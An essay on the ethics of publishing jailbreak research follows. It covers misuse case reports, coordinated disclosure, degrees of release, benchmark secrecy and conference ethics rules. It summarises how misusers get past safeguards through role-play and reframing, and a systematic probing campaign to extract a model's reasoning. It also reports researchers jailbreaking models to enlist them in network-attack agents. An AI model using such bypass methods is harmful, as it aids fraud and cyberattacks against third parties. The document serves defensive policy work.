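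Simple reframing is also a sensible choice for someone misusing a model, because it needs no special software or access to the model's internal values, which companies keep private. In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and template attacks also worked far more often than attacks that altered the surface of the text.

A similarity between misusers' methods and published ones does not show that the misusers read the papers. Panfilov and colleagues note that people discovered some of these strategies before researchers built automated attacks to imitate them. A researcher and a fraudster who both use role-play may have copied it from the same internet forum, or each may have come up with it independently.

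One case in Anthropic's report looks much more like research. An AI company that was secretly trying to copy Claude's abilities sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. It wanted training data rather than help with a crime, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary criminals, but it shows that some misusers with enough money and skill will search systematically.

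Simple reframing may also become less effective. Panfilov and colleagues tested over 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. They expect human red-teamers to become less effective for the same reason, while stronger open-weight models become better attackers. However, experts at the UK AI Security Institute found that more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, so people who misuse these techniques may not have to change their methods soon.

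The published cases suggest that simple reframing is common, but they cannot show that most misusers rely on it. Companies describe a few selected operations without giving the total number. They also usually summarize the prompts, so readers often cannot tell whether a person or a search program wrote them.

### Is the harm still small?

In 2025, Panfilov and colleagues wrote that real-world harm from jailbroken models "remains rather limited", citing earlier writers, one of whom doubted there was any. In January of that year, Google took a similar view of AI misuse in general, calling AI "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers*. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described the jailbreak attempts the company had seen as basic.

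This view was reasonable when models mainly answered questions, often with information available elsewhere, but models can now carry out long tasks themselves. By November 2025, according to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), attackers were using malware that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running. In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, though Google may have stopped them before they used the attack. Six months later, Google announced in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Anthropic's cases include breaches that took two to three hours and individuals who attacked dozens of victims at once.

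The claim that AI misuse does little harm is out of date for cybercrime. The sceptics still have a point about jailbreaks, because people can do harm with AI without jailbreaking it. Google did not identify the model behind the May attack or show that anyone had jailbroken it. Anthropic also says that none of the cyber operations it describes depended on an entirely new technique, and that most of the political propaganda it found attracted little or no genuine attention.

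### Why missing evidence proves little

The lack of academic papers in these reports might suggest that misusers don't read them. But investigators see what a user typed, and rarely what the user had read beforehand. Suppose that when a misuser did learn from a paper, a report would mention it only one time in ten, and that no report would mention a paper otherwise. If the chance that a particular misuser had used a paper was 50% to begin with, then after a report that mentions none it is

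(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 47%.

The report doesn't mention this, but its absence has barely changed the estimate. Its absence from many reports would be stronger evidence if the reports were independent, but they come from a few companies with similar methods.

Companies are least likely to detect the most successful misuse. A company may never notice a request that looks harmless, and it sees only its own part of an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), misusers seldom keep to one platform and may use different models at different stages. Nobody monitors a model running on a misuser's own computer. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

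Companies choose which cases of misuse to publish. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases it found, which "aren't typical misuse". A company has reasons to prefer cases it caught, and security firms have reasons to make threats sound serious because they sell protection.

Chat logs that hackers accidentally left exposed online avoid some of these problems, because no AI company selected them. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), researchers at the security group Cisco Talos studied such logs and found hackers of all skill levels easily getting past safeguards, mostly on closed commercial models. This sample is still skewed, because it includes only hackers careless enough to expose their logs.

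## Does publishing an attack help defenders or misusers more?

Case reports rarely show whether a misuser learned from a paper, so people debating publication mostly reason from how attackers and defenders are likely to behave. Much of this reasoning comes from computer security, where researchers and companies argued for years over who should be told about a software flaw and when.

### The case for openness

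People who favour publishing attacks usually say that misusers will find the flaw anyway, that defenders cannot repair a flaw they don't know about, that secrecy makes people trust a weak system, and that publicity makes companies act.

Other people sometimes find a flaw at about the same time as the researcher. *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) describes an attack that copied part of the model behind ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Carlini's group published the attack. A week after the group published, someone else published the same attack, which they had discovered independently. AI may make such coincidences common. In a message to a security mailing list, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) points out that several groups using language models had reported the same software flaw while the first report was still secret. Bachmeyer concludes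 that nobody should agree to keep AI-discovered flaws secret, because a criminal with a similar model may already have found them.

Whether publishing a jailbreak helps defenders or misusers more depends largely on how well defended the target model is. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that give the model a persona, justifies its publication on the grounds that jailbreaks already circulate freely among the people who make them. That is a good argument when the target is weakly defended. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 were so easy to find in FAR.AI's test that publishing another would save a misuser very little work. But a published jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood the same test, could save a misuser a lot of work.

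Researchers also argue that if they don't publish, another researcher will. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and ask instead whether people outside the scientific community would discover the same thing. They seem right, since a rule about publishing would also apply to the other researcher.

Defenders need to know about a flaw to repair it, which is a reason to tell only the people who can make the repair. For a chatbot that runs on one company's computers, that is one company. The case for telling everyone is stronger when the researcher doesn't know who all the defenders are. Carlini reported about a hundred ordinary website flaws to the sites' developers and mostly never published them, because nobody else would have learned much. Carlini does publish an attack when it belongs to a new class, since repairing one example leaves every similar system exposed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking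 of Black-Box LLMs* gives a similar reason for publishing, that its class of attack matters to defenders who have nothing to do with jailbreaks.

People choosing a model can have false confidence in its safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor, so customers could learn that a model had improved but not whether its safeguards were good. FAR.AI corrected this by publishing what each model cost to break, while deliberately withholding some attacks. Customers need to know the result, but having the jailbreak doesn't help them.

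The evidence that publicity makes companies act is mixed. Private reports can fail. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the maker of Grok, a universal jailbreak with screenshots of extremely dangerous answers, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure explains why Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks from anyone but is much more restrictive about jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government intervened over Fable 5.

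But much publicity has achieved nothing. DeepSeek released a new model that was still vulnerable to a jailbreak already posted on social media, and the developers of the weaker models in FAR.AI's test had not adopted defences that their competitors had described publicly. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that the policies lagged behind both research and real incidents. Publicity probably works best when it reaches someone with power over the company, such as a government or a large customer, and most jailbreak papers don't reach such people.

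### The case for restraint

People who favour withholding attacks argue that publication helps people who couldn't have found the flaw themselves, that misusers move faster than defenders, that some flaws can't be fully fixed, and that nobody can take a publication back.

Publishing an attack makes the most difference to people who can use the research but couldn't have done it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone" of skill. An intelligence agency may not need the paper, and someone who can't follow it gains nothing from it. How many people fall in the zone depends on what the researcher releases. Almost anyone can paste a working prompt into a chatbot, but few fraudsters could turn equations into a search program. The known misuse cases fit this pattern, as most involved simple cover stories or copied prompts.

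In ordinary software, a serious worry is that attackers will use a disclosed flaw before defenders can deal with it. According to figures from the security company Rapid7, cited by Lent and colleagues, attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said that defenders in some cases have only days to deal with a disclosed flaw, and expected AI to shorten that time further. Lent and colleagues see this time pressure as a reason for openness, because busy defenders need as much help as possible.

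In *AI Openness*, a report from OpenUK, Saini describes security companies that collect AI-discovered flaws privately, prepare repairs in secret, and deliver them to paying subscribers or approved members before telling the public. The companies justify this by saying that an attacker can use a published repair to work out an attack within hours. The drawback, Saini points out, is that the security of free, open-source software comes to depend on commercial subscriptions.

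A company that runs its own language model has an advantage over most software makers because it doesn't have to publish its repairs, which attackers could use to work out the original flaw. A published attack is dangerous until the company repairs the flaw, and a researcher can avoid most of that period by telling the company before publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the norms of software security suit AI, mainly because a fix may not exist. They think AI researchers took both their concepts and their conclusions from an older debate about software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence, because someone can usually write and distribute a patch. In biology, however, learning how a virus could become more dangerous does not produce a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe advise AI researchers to look at a wider range of neighbouring fields, such as biology, before settling on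 a policy.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply, in effect, that the software norms fit well enough, because companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it. Google has argued that such fixes need long-term work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a fix. A company can often block a reported jailbreak and its close variants within days or weeks, but nobody knows how to remove the underlying weakness.

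This contrast also overstates how reliable software repairs are. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models attack and repair software. After a repair had stopped the original attack, a different attack succeeded in 92 of 524 tests, or about 18%. More importantly, Shevlane and Dafoe's warning is a much stronger objection to publishing everything immediately than to the norm Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to import, which is to tell the maker privately and publish later.

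The last argument for restraint is that a researcher can delay publication but can't undo it. This is a good reason to pause when the danger is unclear. But waiting can do harm if misusers already know about the flaw, and a temporary delay can become permanent. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's reward programme forbids participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent.

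### A twelve-month example

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments interact. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a chatbot's safeguards. If the researcher says nothing, misusers find it unaided after d months (here 2) and then do 10 units of harm a month. If the researcher publishes, many more people learn of it at once, and they do 40 units of harm a month until the company repairs it, which takes m months (here 1). The harm over a year is as follows.

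| Choice | Formula | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 10 × (12 − d) | 100 |
| Publish at once | 40 × m | 40 |
| Report privately | 10 × (m − d), or 0 if m is below d | 0 |
| Publish a flaw that nobody can repair | 40 × 12 | 480 |

The figure of 100 for silence depends on how soon misusers find the flaw. If they needed eight months, silence would cause 40 units of harm, the same as publishing. If they never found it, silence would cause none. So anyone who thinks publishing is better than silence has to believe that misusers would find the flaw fairly soon on their own.

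The figure of 40 for publishing depends on a quick repair. If the repair took more than two and a half months, publishing would do more harm than saying nothing. The figure also depends on how many extra misusers the publication attracts, so the form of release matters a lot.

Private reporting does no harm here because the company repairs the flaw before misusers find it. Even if misusers had the flaw from the start, a one-month repair would limit the harm to 10 units. But private reporting depends on the company acting. If the company ignores the report, the harm is the same 100 units as with silence. If publicity would get the flaw repaired in one month, publishing would be the better choice only if the private repair took more than six months. A researcher can reduce the risk of delay by setting the company a deadline. If the company did nothing for three months, and the researcher then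 published and got a repair a month later, the total harm would be 50 units.

The figure of 480 assumes that no repair is possible and that publication quadruples the monthly harm. If publication only gave the same misusers a two-month head start, the total would be 120, not much more than without publication.

Researchers often don't know in advance whether a repair will work. If p is the chance of a successful repair within a month, the expected harm from publishing at once is

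40p + 480(1 − p),

which is below 100 only if p is more than about 86%. A partial repair has to meet the same standard. If the company's update reduces misuse after the first month without ending it, the update has to stop at least 86% of it for publishing to beat silence. Given how often attackers get around repairs to language models, that is a demanding requirement.

With these numbers, immediate publication never does better than a private report that leads to an equally fast repair. The argument for immediate publication must therefore rest on benefits the example leaves out, such as lessons for other developers or warnings to people who can protect themselves.

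### If nobody can repair the flaw

Carlini thinks researchers should publish a flaw soonest when nobody can repair it, because giving the maker time to fix it would achieve nothing. In the example, by contrast, these flaws are the worst ones to publish.

One of Carlini's cases is Glaze, a tool that adds faint noise to artists' pictures to stop AI systems from learning from them. Artists can't update copies of their pictures that other people have saved, so someone who wants to train a model on the pictures can save them now and wait for a researcher to break Glaze. While a researcher who has broken it stays silent, more artists post work believing that Glaze protects it. Carlini and colleagues sent the makers of Glaze a draft to check for errors, but saw no reason to wait for a fix before publishing.

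The twelve-month example assumes that monthly harm never falls without a repair. That is wrong for Glaze, because an artist who hears about the attack can stop posting pictures. It is closer to the truth for most jailbreaks, because people targeted by a fraudster's AI-written emails can't protect themselves by avoiding the chatbot, and the fraudster has good reason to keep using it.

Carlini's argument applies to jailbreaks when someone can act on the warning. A business might switch to another model, or a developer might delay its next open-weight release until the safeguards are better. In the example, publishing a flaw that can't be fixed would be better than keeping it secret if responses like these ended the harm within two and a half months. These responses can't end the harm from an open-weight model that misusers have already downloaded.

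Carlini also once kept a flaw secret for four years. As a first-year student at Berkeley, Carlini found a way to change other students' enrolment in the university's computer system. The flaw was simple, but nobody could repair it because everyone who had built the system had left. Students had to use the system, and no other university was likely to adopt it, so a warning would have helped only attackers. The deciding factor in both cases seems to be whether anyone who hears the warning can do something about the flaw.

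### Are most jailbreak papers worth writing?

If defenders learn nothing from a paper, even a small risk of misuse is hard to justify. Rando, in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), argues that most new work on jailbreaks teaches them nothing. The typical paper varies a method already known to work on the models it tests and reports a 5% higher success rate. The variation is usually a new fictional scenario for role-play. Rando compares this to research groups competing for slightly better scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

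Rando contrasts this work with research on buffer overflows, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. After a well-known article explained how to exploit them, the important later work found fundamentally new ways to exploit them or ways to prevent them. Researchers did not produce hundreds of papers with slightly different overflows.

Rando thinks a jailbreak paper is worthwhile if it reveals a weakness that people didn't know about. It might break a defence whose makers say it is robust, or examine a new kind of system, such as one that handles images or acts on a user's behalf. Another role-play scenario or encoding would not qualify. Neither would a small change that revives an attack a developer has blocked, since researchers already expect that. For example, a paper showing that the cinema's chatbot leaks endings while it books a user's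 tickets might qualify, but one in which another pretend film critic gets an ending out of it would not.

The ICLR Blogposts version of the essay adds some replies Rando has heard. One is that researchers judge their own work badly, and each will think their paper is the exception. Rando agrees, and suggests asking colleagues and outside reviewers while a project is still taking shape. Another is that incremental work brings people into the field and builds shared knowledge, which may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, but would prefer newcomers to learn on problems where their work is more likely to change something.

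A variety of attacks can also be useful in itself, as it was when Anthropic trained its safety classifiers. But a developer who can generate variations with a language model, as Anthropic did, doesn't need a published paper on each one.

Rando's test is less useful for deciding whether to publish an evaluation of a particular product. Trying an old jailbreak on DeepSeek's newest model added little to researchers' understanding of how jailbreaks work, but it gave the model's users important information about its safeguards.

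The test also does not determine how much to release. Publishing another role-play scenario gives defenders and misusers little help, and about equally so. Rando wants papers that reveal new weaknesses in systems everyone thought were robust, but those are also the papers a misuser would most like to read.

### Degrees of release

Researchers can publish only part of an attack. The main options differ in how much work they leave for a misuser and in who can check the result.

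| What the researcher releases | What a misuser still has to do | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Full code and prompts | Run the code or copy the prompts | Anyone |
| The method, without prompts or code | Rebuild the attack | Anyone able to rebuild it |
| Findings only, such as success rates | Find an attack, with some idea of which models are weak | Almost nobody |
| Findings, with full records for vetted reviewers | The same, unless a reviewer leaks the records | The approved reviewers |

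*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, names the general strategies that worked, which other papers had already described. It withholds the exact prompts because publishing them might help misusers without adding much for researchers, who can request them. This is a sensible compromise for well-known strategies, but it isn't always possible. *Blind Compliance*, for example, analyses the wording of a particular jailbreak and could not make its argument without reproducing the text.

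*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents can now rebuild many published methods from the papers that describe them. Publishing a full method but withholding the code therefore gives defenders less extra time than it used to. Withholding essential details of the method, or publishing only the findings, should give them more.

### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

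The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 combines published findings with access for vetted reviewers. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible, and judged each item by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. For each category of harm, they asked how severe, widespread and reversible the damage could be, and whether the content has any lawful use. They also asked how sophisticated the likely misusers are, and whether they lack information or materials, because instructions help people more if they can get the materials.

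They published an overall grade and Resilience Gap for each of the eight models, results for each category of harm and each type of attack pooled across all eight, the scoring rules, and the judge's error rates. They withheld the names of the specific attacks, the reworked prompts, the code, and the judge's components and instructions. They also withheld any breakdown for a single model, so a reader can't look up which model is weakest on weapons or which type of attack works best against a particular model.

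For weapons of mass destruction, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than the pooled figure, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialized knowledge stops most people from causing them. They scrutinized child sexual exploitation just as closely, since that content has no lawful purpose, but they plan to publish results for each model in future because child-safety experts told them this would help organizations that respond to the abuse. They will publish those results only with margins of error, which the current judge is not accurate enough to support.

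All eight models are open-weight, which strengthens the case for withholding the attacks. In the twelve-month example, the figure for such models would be closer to 480 units than to 40.

Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the benchmark's prompts. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately. By contrast, JailbreakBench, another benchmark, requires people who submit attacks to release them.

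The drawback of the MLCommons policy is that outsiders cannot replicate the results. Another laboratory could download the same eight models, but it couldn't run the same attacks or use the same judge. If it built its own and got different figures, nobody could tell whether the attacks, the judge or a mistake explained the difference. Readers of the paper already can't explain why the judge's false-alarm rate on the answers that people labelled is too high to fit the main results, though someone with the full records probably could.

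MLCommons keeps those records for authorized auditors and researchers, and says that checking should not depend on a developer's word alone. The same standard ought to apply to MLCommons, but the only outside check it has reported so far is a review by one of its own member organizations of how it implemented the attacks.

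## What do researchers do about misuse when they publish?

MLCommons decided item by item what to release from its benchmark and explained its decisions. Most researchers who publish attacks on language technology report doing much less.

Lent and colleagues measured this in 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. The papers came from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. The researchers searched for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor" (a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model), and left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid skewing the results. They then checked each paper by hand, starting with any ethics section and ending with a full-text search for words such as "ethic" and "disclose".

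They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers. None of the papers reported a coordinated disclosure, which means telling a system's maker about a flaw before publishing it. There was no usable public code for 36% of the papers, sometimes because the link was broken or led to an empty folder. Papers on backdoors discussed misuse most, and papers on adversarial attacks discussed it least. Some researchers who proposed defences wrote that nobody could misuse their work, while others pointed out that an attacker could study a published defence to get around it.

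The absence of disclosures is partly excusable. Lent and colleagues acknowledge that many of the papers attacked small models that the researchers had trained themselves, or old ones such as BERT. There is no need to disclose a flaw in a model that exists only for one experiment. But people still use BERT widely, and Google distributes an official version, so researchers who attacked it could have told Google. Researchers who attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't mention disclosure either, though some may have disclosed a flaw without writing about it.

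The figure for missing code is harder to interpret. Lent and colleagues count missing code as a failing because defenders then have to rebuild the attack, but they did not record why it was missing. Their data therefore do not distinguish researchers who withheld code to prevent misuse from those who never got round to uploading it.

### Comparison with computer security

In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) examined by hand all 1,154 papers published at four leading computer-security conferences in 2024. Several people coded the first 460 papers and compared their results, one person coded each later paper, and the lead author rechecked a random tenth of all the papers. The team found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers (73%) and some mention of disclosing a vulnerability in 257 (22%).

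Language researchers were less likely to leave out ethics entirely, with 51% of their papers lacking any discussion of it. But most of the 839 security papers presented proofs, system designs or detection methods rather than specific vulnerabilities or experiments on people, so security researchers had less to discuss.

The difference in disclosure is more informative. None of the 80 papers by language researchers mentioned it. About 18 would have if language researchers had mentioned disclosure as often as security researchers did, so chance can't explain the difference. It is probably partly because security researchers more often attack products that someone maintains. Habit probably matters too, since even the language researchers who attacked commercial models didn't mention disclosure.

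### Researchers who bypass safeguards along the way

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers that each introduce an agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out attacks on computer systems. This field is close to jailbreak research, but the language model is the attacker's tool rather than the target. The danger to outsiders is also more direct, because anyone who obtains such an agent can use it to attack someone else's network.

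Of the papers, 57% recognized that their agent was dual use, but only 15% reported a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito count only restricting access to the agent for security reasons, reporting a flaw to the responsible company, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Including general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, raises the figure to 33%. Also assuming that every paper that didn't mention releasing code had withheld it on purpose would raise it to 70%, but that is very generous. By contrast, 91% described safeguards for their own experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated environment.

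In nine papers (17%), the researchers deliberately got past a model's safeguards so that it would take part in the attack. None of them reported telling the model's provider. In three papers, researchers did contact providers about dangerous abilities they had observed.

These nine papers are about network attacks, so they can't show how often jailbreak researchers report what they find. The researchers may also have used tricks that they assumed the provider already knew. But the papers suggest that some researchers regard bypassing a safeguard as part of setting up an experiment rather than as a flaw to report. Happe and Cito reach the same conclusion. They also found bypasses about as often in peer-reviewed papers as in unreviewed ones, so reviewers do not seem to have objected.

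### The Menlo Report

Many of the ethics rules at security conferences draw on the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. The report adapted principles for medical research to computing, after disputes over research practices such as infiltrating networks of hijacked computers.

The report has four principles. Respect for persons means getting consent from anyone the researcher experiments on. For example, a researcher who wants to jailbreak a cinema's booking chatbot can't use real customers' conversations without their consent. Beneficence means weighing the possible harms against the benefits and keeping people's data confidential. Justice concerns whether the burdens and benefits fall fairly on different groups. Respect for law and public interest includes complying with laws such as those on data protection.

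Beneficence is the principle that bears most directly on publishing a jailbreak, but a researcher who agrees that benefits should outweigh harms still has to work out whether they do. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found the Menlo Report named in only 36 of their 1,154 papers, although they found discussion of considerations that match its principles in 251. The Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without replacing it.

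Conferences were slow to adopt the Menlo Report. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues read 99 calls for papers, which set out conferences' rules, and found that none of the four leading security conferences mentioned the report until 2022. By then, a scandal had made research ethics hard to ignore. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system, without consent, to see whether its developers would accept it. A leading conference accepted their paper, which they later withdrew. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the university's review board had decided that the study did not involve human subjects. Two leading conferences now tell authors that a board's approval is not enough.

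### What conferences require

Conferences on language technology and machine learning have fairly general rules on misuse. The ACL has adopted a code of ethics that asks professionals to consider whether people will use their work responsibly. Kaffee and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ACL conferences had recently made ethics statements mandatory, but that existing checklists for authors did not cover dual use.

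NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, goes further in its code of ethics. It expects authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as conditions on who may use them, and to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure when they expose a security vulnerability. But under NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), the main purpose of ethics review is to give authors feedback, and rejection is reserved for rare, gross violations. Outsiders can seldom see how this works in practice, because NeurIPS (2026) lets authors decide whether to make the ethics reviews of their accepted papers public.

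The main security conferences have more specific rules, although these differ considerably. The table shows the 2026 requirements at USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS, NDSS, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS. The ACM CCS entry comes from its *Call for Papers*, and the last three come from Happe and Cito's comparison.

| Conference | Ethics section | Mitigation of harm | Disclosure to the maker |
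|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Every paper | List the harms, the steps taken, and the harms that remain | Before submission, unless the authors justify a delay |
| IEEE S&P | Every paper, but it may say "None" | Describe the steps taken if the research uses sensitive data | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions |
| ACM CCS | Papers that raise ethical concerns | Describe the steps taken, if a section is needed | Follows the USENIX policy |
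| NDSS | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |
| EuroS&P | None, but authors must weigh harms and benefits | No stated rule | No stated rule |
| AsiaCCS | No stated rule | No stated rule | No stated rule |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. At USENIX Security, the chairs can do this without sending the paper to reviewers if the ethics statement is missing or inadequate. At IEEE S&P, an ethics committee examines papers that reviewers flag and can recommend rejection.

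USENIX asks the most of authors. They must consider everyone the research might affect, and explain separately why they went ahead with the research and why they decided to publish it. If two ethical principles conflict, they must say which they followed and why. USENIX also tells authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

USENIX requires authors to share their code and data with reviewers and keep them public after acceptance, which could force the release of a working attack. It therefore makes an exception for attacks that people could misuse before defences are in place, provided the authors explain what they have withheld. ACM CCS has a similar exception and encourages authors to offer a partial or redacted version.

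The rules for disclosing vulnerabilities are broad enough to cover jailbreaks. IEEE S&P's rules include "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", and USENIX lists jailbreaks among the attacks it wants papers about. But a researcher who bypasses a safeguard only to get an experiment running may not recognize the bypass as a vulnerability. Happe and Cito think authors should have to report such bypasses explicitly.

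### A checklist with predictable answers

Kaffee and colleagues proposed a dual-use checklist that conferences could add to their existing checklists. In their survey of 48 researchers, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their work, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 32% took no steps to prevent misuse.

The checklist has eight questions. The first is whether the authors have outlined the intended use of what they created. The next four are whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. The last three are whether the authors used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them on the subject, and whether its ethics board reviewed and approved the work for dual use.

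Lent and colleagues rightly object that security researchers will typically answer "yes" to the questions about military use, oppression and manipulation. A method for getting a hostile film review past a sentiment classifier might also get propaganda past a moderation system, so its author should answer "yes" to the question about manipulation. Someone releasing a universal jailbreak for a leading chatbot should also answer "yes", though the jailbreak could do far more harm. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, a reviewer can't use it to decide which papers need attention.

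Kaffee and colleagues describe the checklist as a starting point for discussion. It may work that way for someone who builds translation software and has never considered how others might misuse it, but a researcher who designs attacks presumably already knows that attackers could use them.

This objection doesn't apply to the questions about institutions, but a careful researcher at a university that offers no relevant training has to answer "no", while a careless one elsewhere can answer "yes". Approval by an ethics board is not very informative either. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that such boards often lack expertise in computer security or decline to review studies without human subjects.

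It would be more useful to ask how much work a release saves a misuser, as Maple and colleagues do, and then what its authors did to reduce that saving. The alternatives from Lent and colleagues and from Happe and Cito come closer to this.

Lent and colleagues want researchers to plan for harm from the start, including any harm from not doing the study, and to explain their choices in the main text. They recommend contacting affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. Researchers should also release code where appropriate or explain why they haven't. Lent and colleagues ask for tests in more languages, since 97% of the papers they examined used English and attackers can exploit languages in which safeguards are weaker. Researchers should seek consent from the communities that speak those languages, though waiting for consent could leave a weakness open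 for longer.

Happe and Cito's checklist is closer to the USENIX rules. Authors should identify who might be affected, weigh the harms and benefits, describe realistic misuse, and either mitigate each harm or admit that it remains. Three further requirements suit language models particularly well. Authors should report safeguard bypasses to the model's provider, advise defenders on how to protect themselves, and consider how better models would change the risk. The last matters because an agent that fails at most attacks today may succeed once its user connects it to a newer model, but only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that future models could make the agent more open to abuse.

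### Does a better statement change behaviour?

Happe and Cito doubt that the 2026 rules will close the gap between recognizing misuse and preventing it, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing about harm. Their own figures don't show whether they are right. Of the 31 papers whose authors recognized dual use, seven (23%) included a concrete countermeasure, compared with one of the other 23 (4%). With so few papers, the difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, authors who mention dual use may simply be more careful, in which case requiring everyone else to mention it would achieve little.

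Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them senior. USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in every paper in 2025, and rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. More than half of the interviewees said such sections helped them reflect on their research, and one recalled thinking more about ethics than for any other conference. But two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section, and one conference chair said almost everyone they had talked to hated the requirement.

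Both reactions are believable, and interviews with 20 volunteers can't show which is more common. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. Thinking harder about ethics doesn't necessarily lead anyone to withhold a prompt or contact a company.

Interviewees often complained that ethics committees see a study only after the researchers have finished it. Late review is a serious problem for experiments on people, since nobody can undo the mistreatment of a participant. It matters less for jailbreaks, where much of the possible harm comes from publication. Researchers who first think about misuse while writing the ethics section can still remove the working prompts and tell the model's maker.

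Rules that require a specific action seem more likely to change behaviour than rules that require a discussion. USENIX, for example, tells authors to state whom they have informed about a vulnerability and what happened next. An author can make up a paragraph about weighing harms and benefits in a few minutes, but a false claim to have contacted a company could be exposed. Existing surveys can't test whether such rules work, because they mostly cover papers written before the 2026 rules.

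The threat of rejection also has limits. Hantke and colleagues interviewed one person who had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another later accept it. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P also allow authors to post their papers online during review, so misusers may read about an attack months before a committee considers whether to publish it. Rejecting the paper at that point may hurt the author's career, but the attack will still be online.

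## Whom should a researcher tell, when, and with what protection?

To get a jailbreak repaired before it appears online, a researcher has to tell someone who can repair it, but few researchers report doing so in their published papers. Software researchers have an established process for this, called coordinated disclosure, in which they agree with a system's maker on how long it has to repair a flaw before they publish. AI companies have copied parts of this process, but it suits jailbreaks imperfectly, and at some companies researchers struggle to find anyone to tell.

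### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Suppose a customer notices that a cinema's booking website sometimes shows one person's tickets to another. The customer reports this privately to the company that makes the booking software, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the flaw. The engineers confirm the report, decide how urgent it is, and write and test a fix. Until the fix is ready, both sides keep the flaw secret under an agreement called an embargo. They then publish a description of the flaw, and every cinema that uses the software installs the new version.

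CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the aim of coordinated vulnerability disclosure as reducing attackers' advantage while people deal with the flaw. Attackers still have an advantage after publication, because they can target any cinema that hasn't installed the fix.

CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has acted as a go-between in such cases since 1988. A researcher might ask for its help when a maker doesn't reply, when the two sides disagree, or when a flaw affects many products. CERT/CC says its staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept, they contact the maker, set a publication date and help test the repair. Where possible, they also share the repair privately with other companies that build on the product. A week or two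 before publication, they show the maker and the researcher a draft of the announcement.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, even if no fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires something difficult, such as changing an industry standard. It considers 45 days already a hard deadline for a large organization. It publishes unfixed flaws because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible way to disclose a flaw often feel they have to go public to force the maker to act.

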